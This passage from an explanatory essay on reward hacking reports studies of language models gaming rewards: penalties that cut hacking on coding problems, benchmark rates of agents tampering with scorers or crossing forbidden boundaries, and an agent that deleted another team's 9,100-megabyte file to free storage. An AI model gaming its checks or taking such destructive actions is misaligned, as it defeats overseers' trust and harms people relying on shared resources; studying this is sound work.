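Penalising the hack itself works better if the designer can detect it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) presents a test environment where researchers can calculate the true reward alongside the one used in training. The researchers subtracted a flat penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 whenever they detected a hack, and the model's true reward recovered and continued to improve during training. On two sets of programming problems from outside the training environment, larger penalties reduced one model's rate of hacking from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the other. When the researchers removed every example of hacking from the data the model imitated before reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout and true reward reached about 0.78.

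The Doom counterpart of the successful penalty is a penalty for self-kills, which a designer can identify from ViZDoom's counters. A penalty for every shot is closer to Google's case, because shots accompany good play as well as self-kills. Even a penalty for the right event can fail to apply, as EnvPool's does when a self-kill coincides with a kill.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for the newer Gemini 4 Neon. These rates combine tampering with the scorer, crossing forbidden boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, so they don't show how common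 each type of cheating is.

In one of the scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion was a success when measured by megabytes freed, just as killing a partner in a cooperative game adds a frag in Doom's original code.
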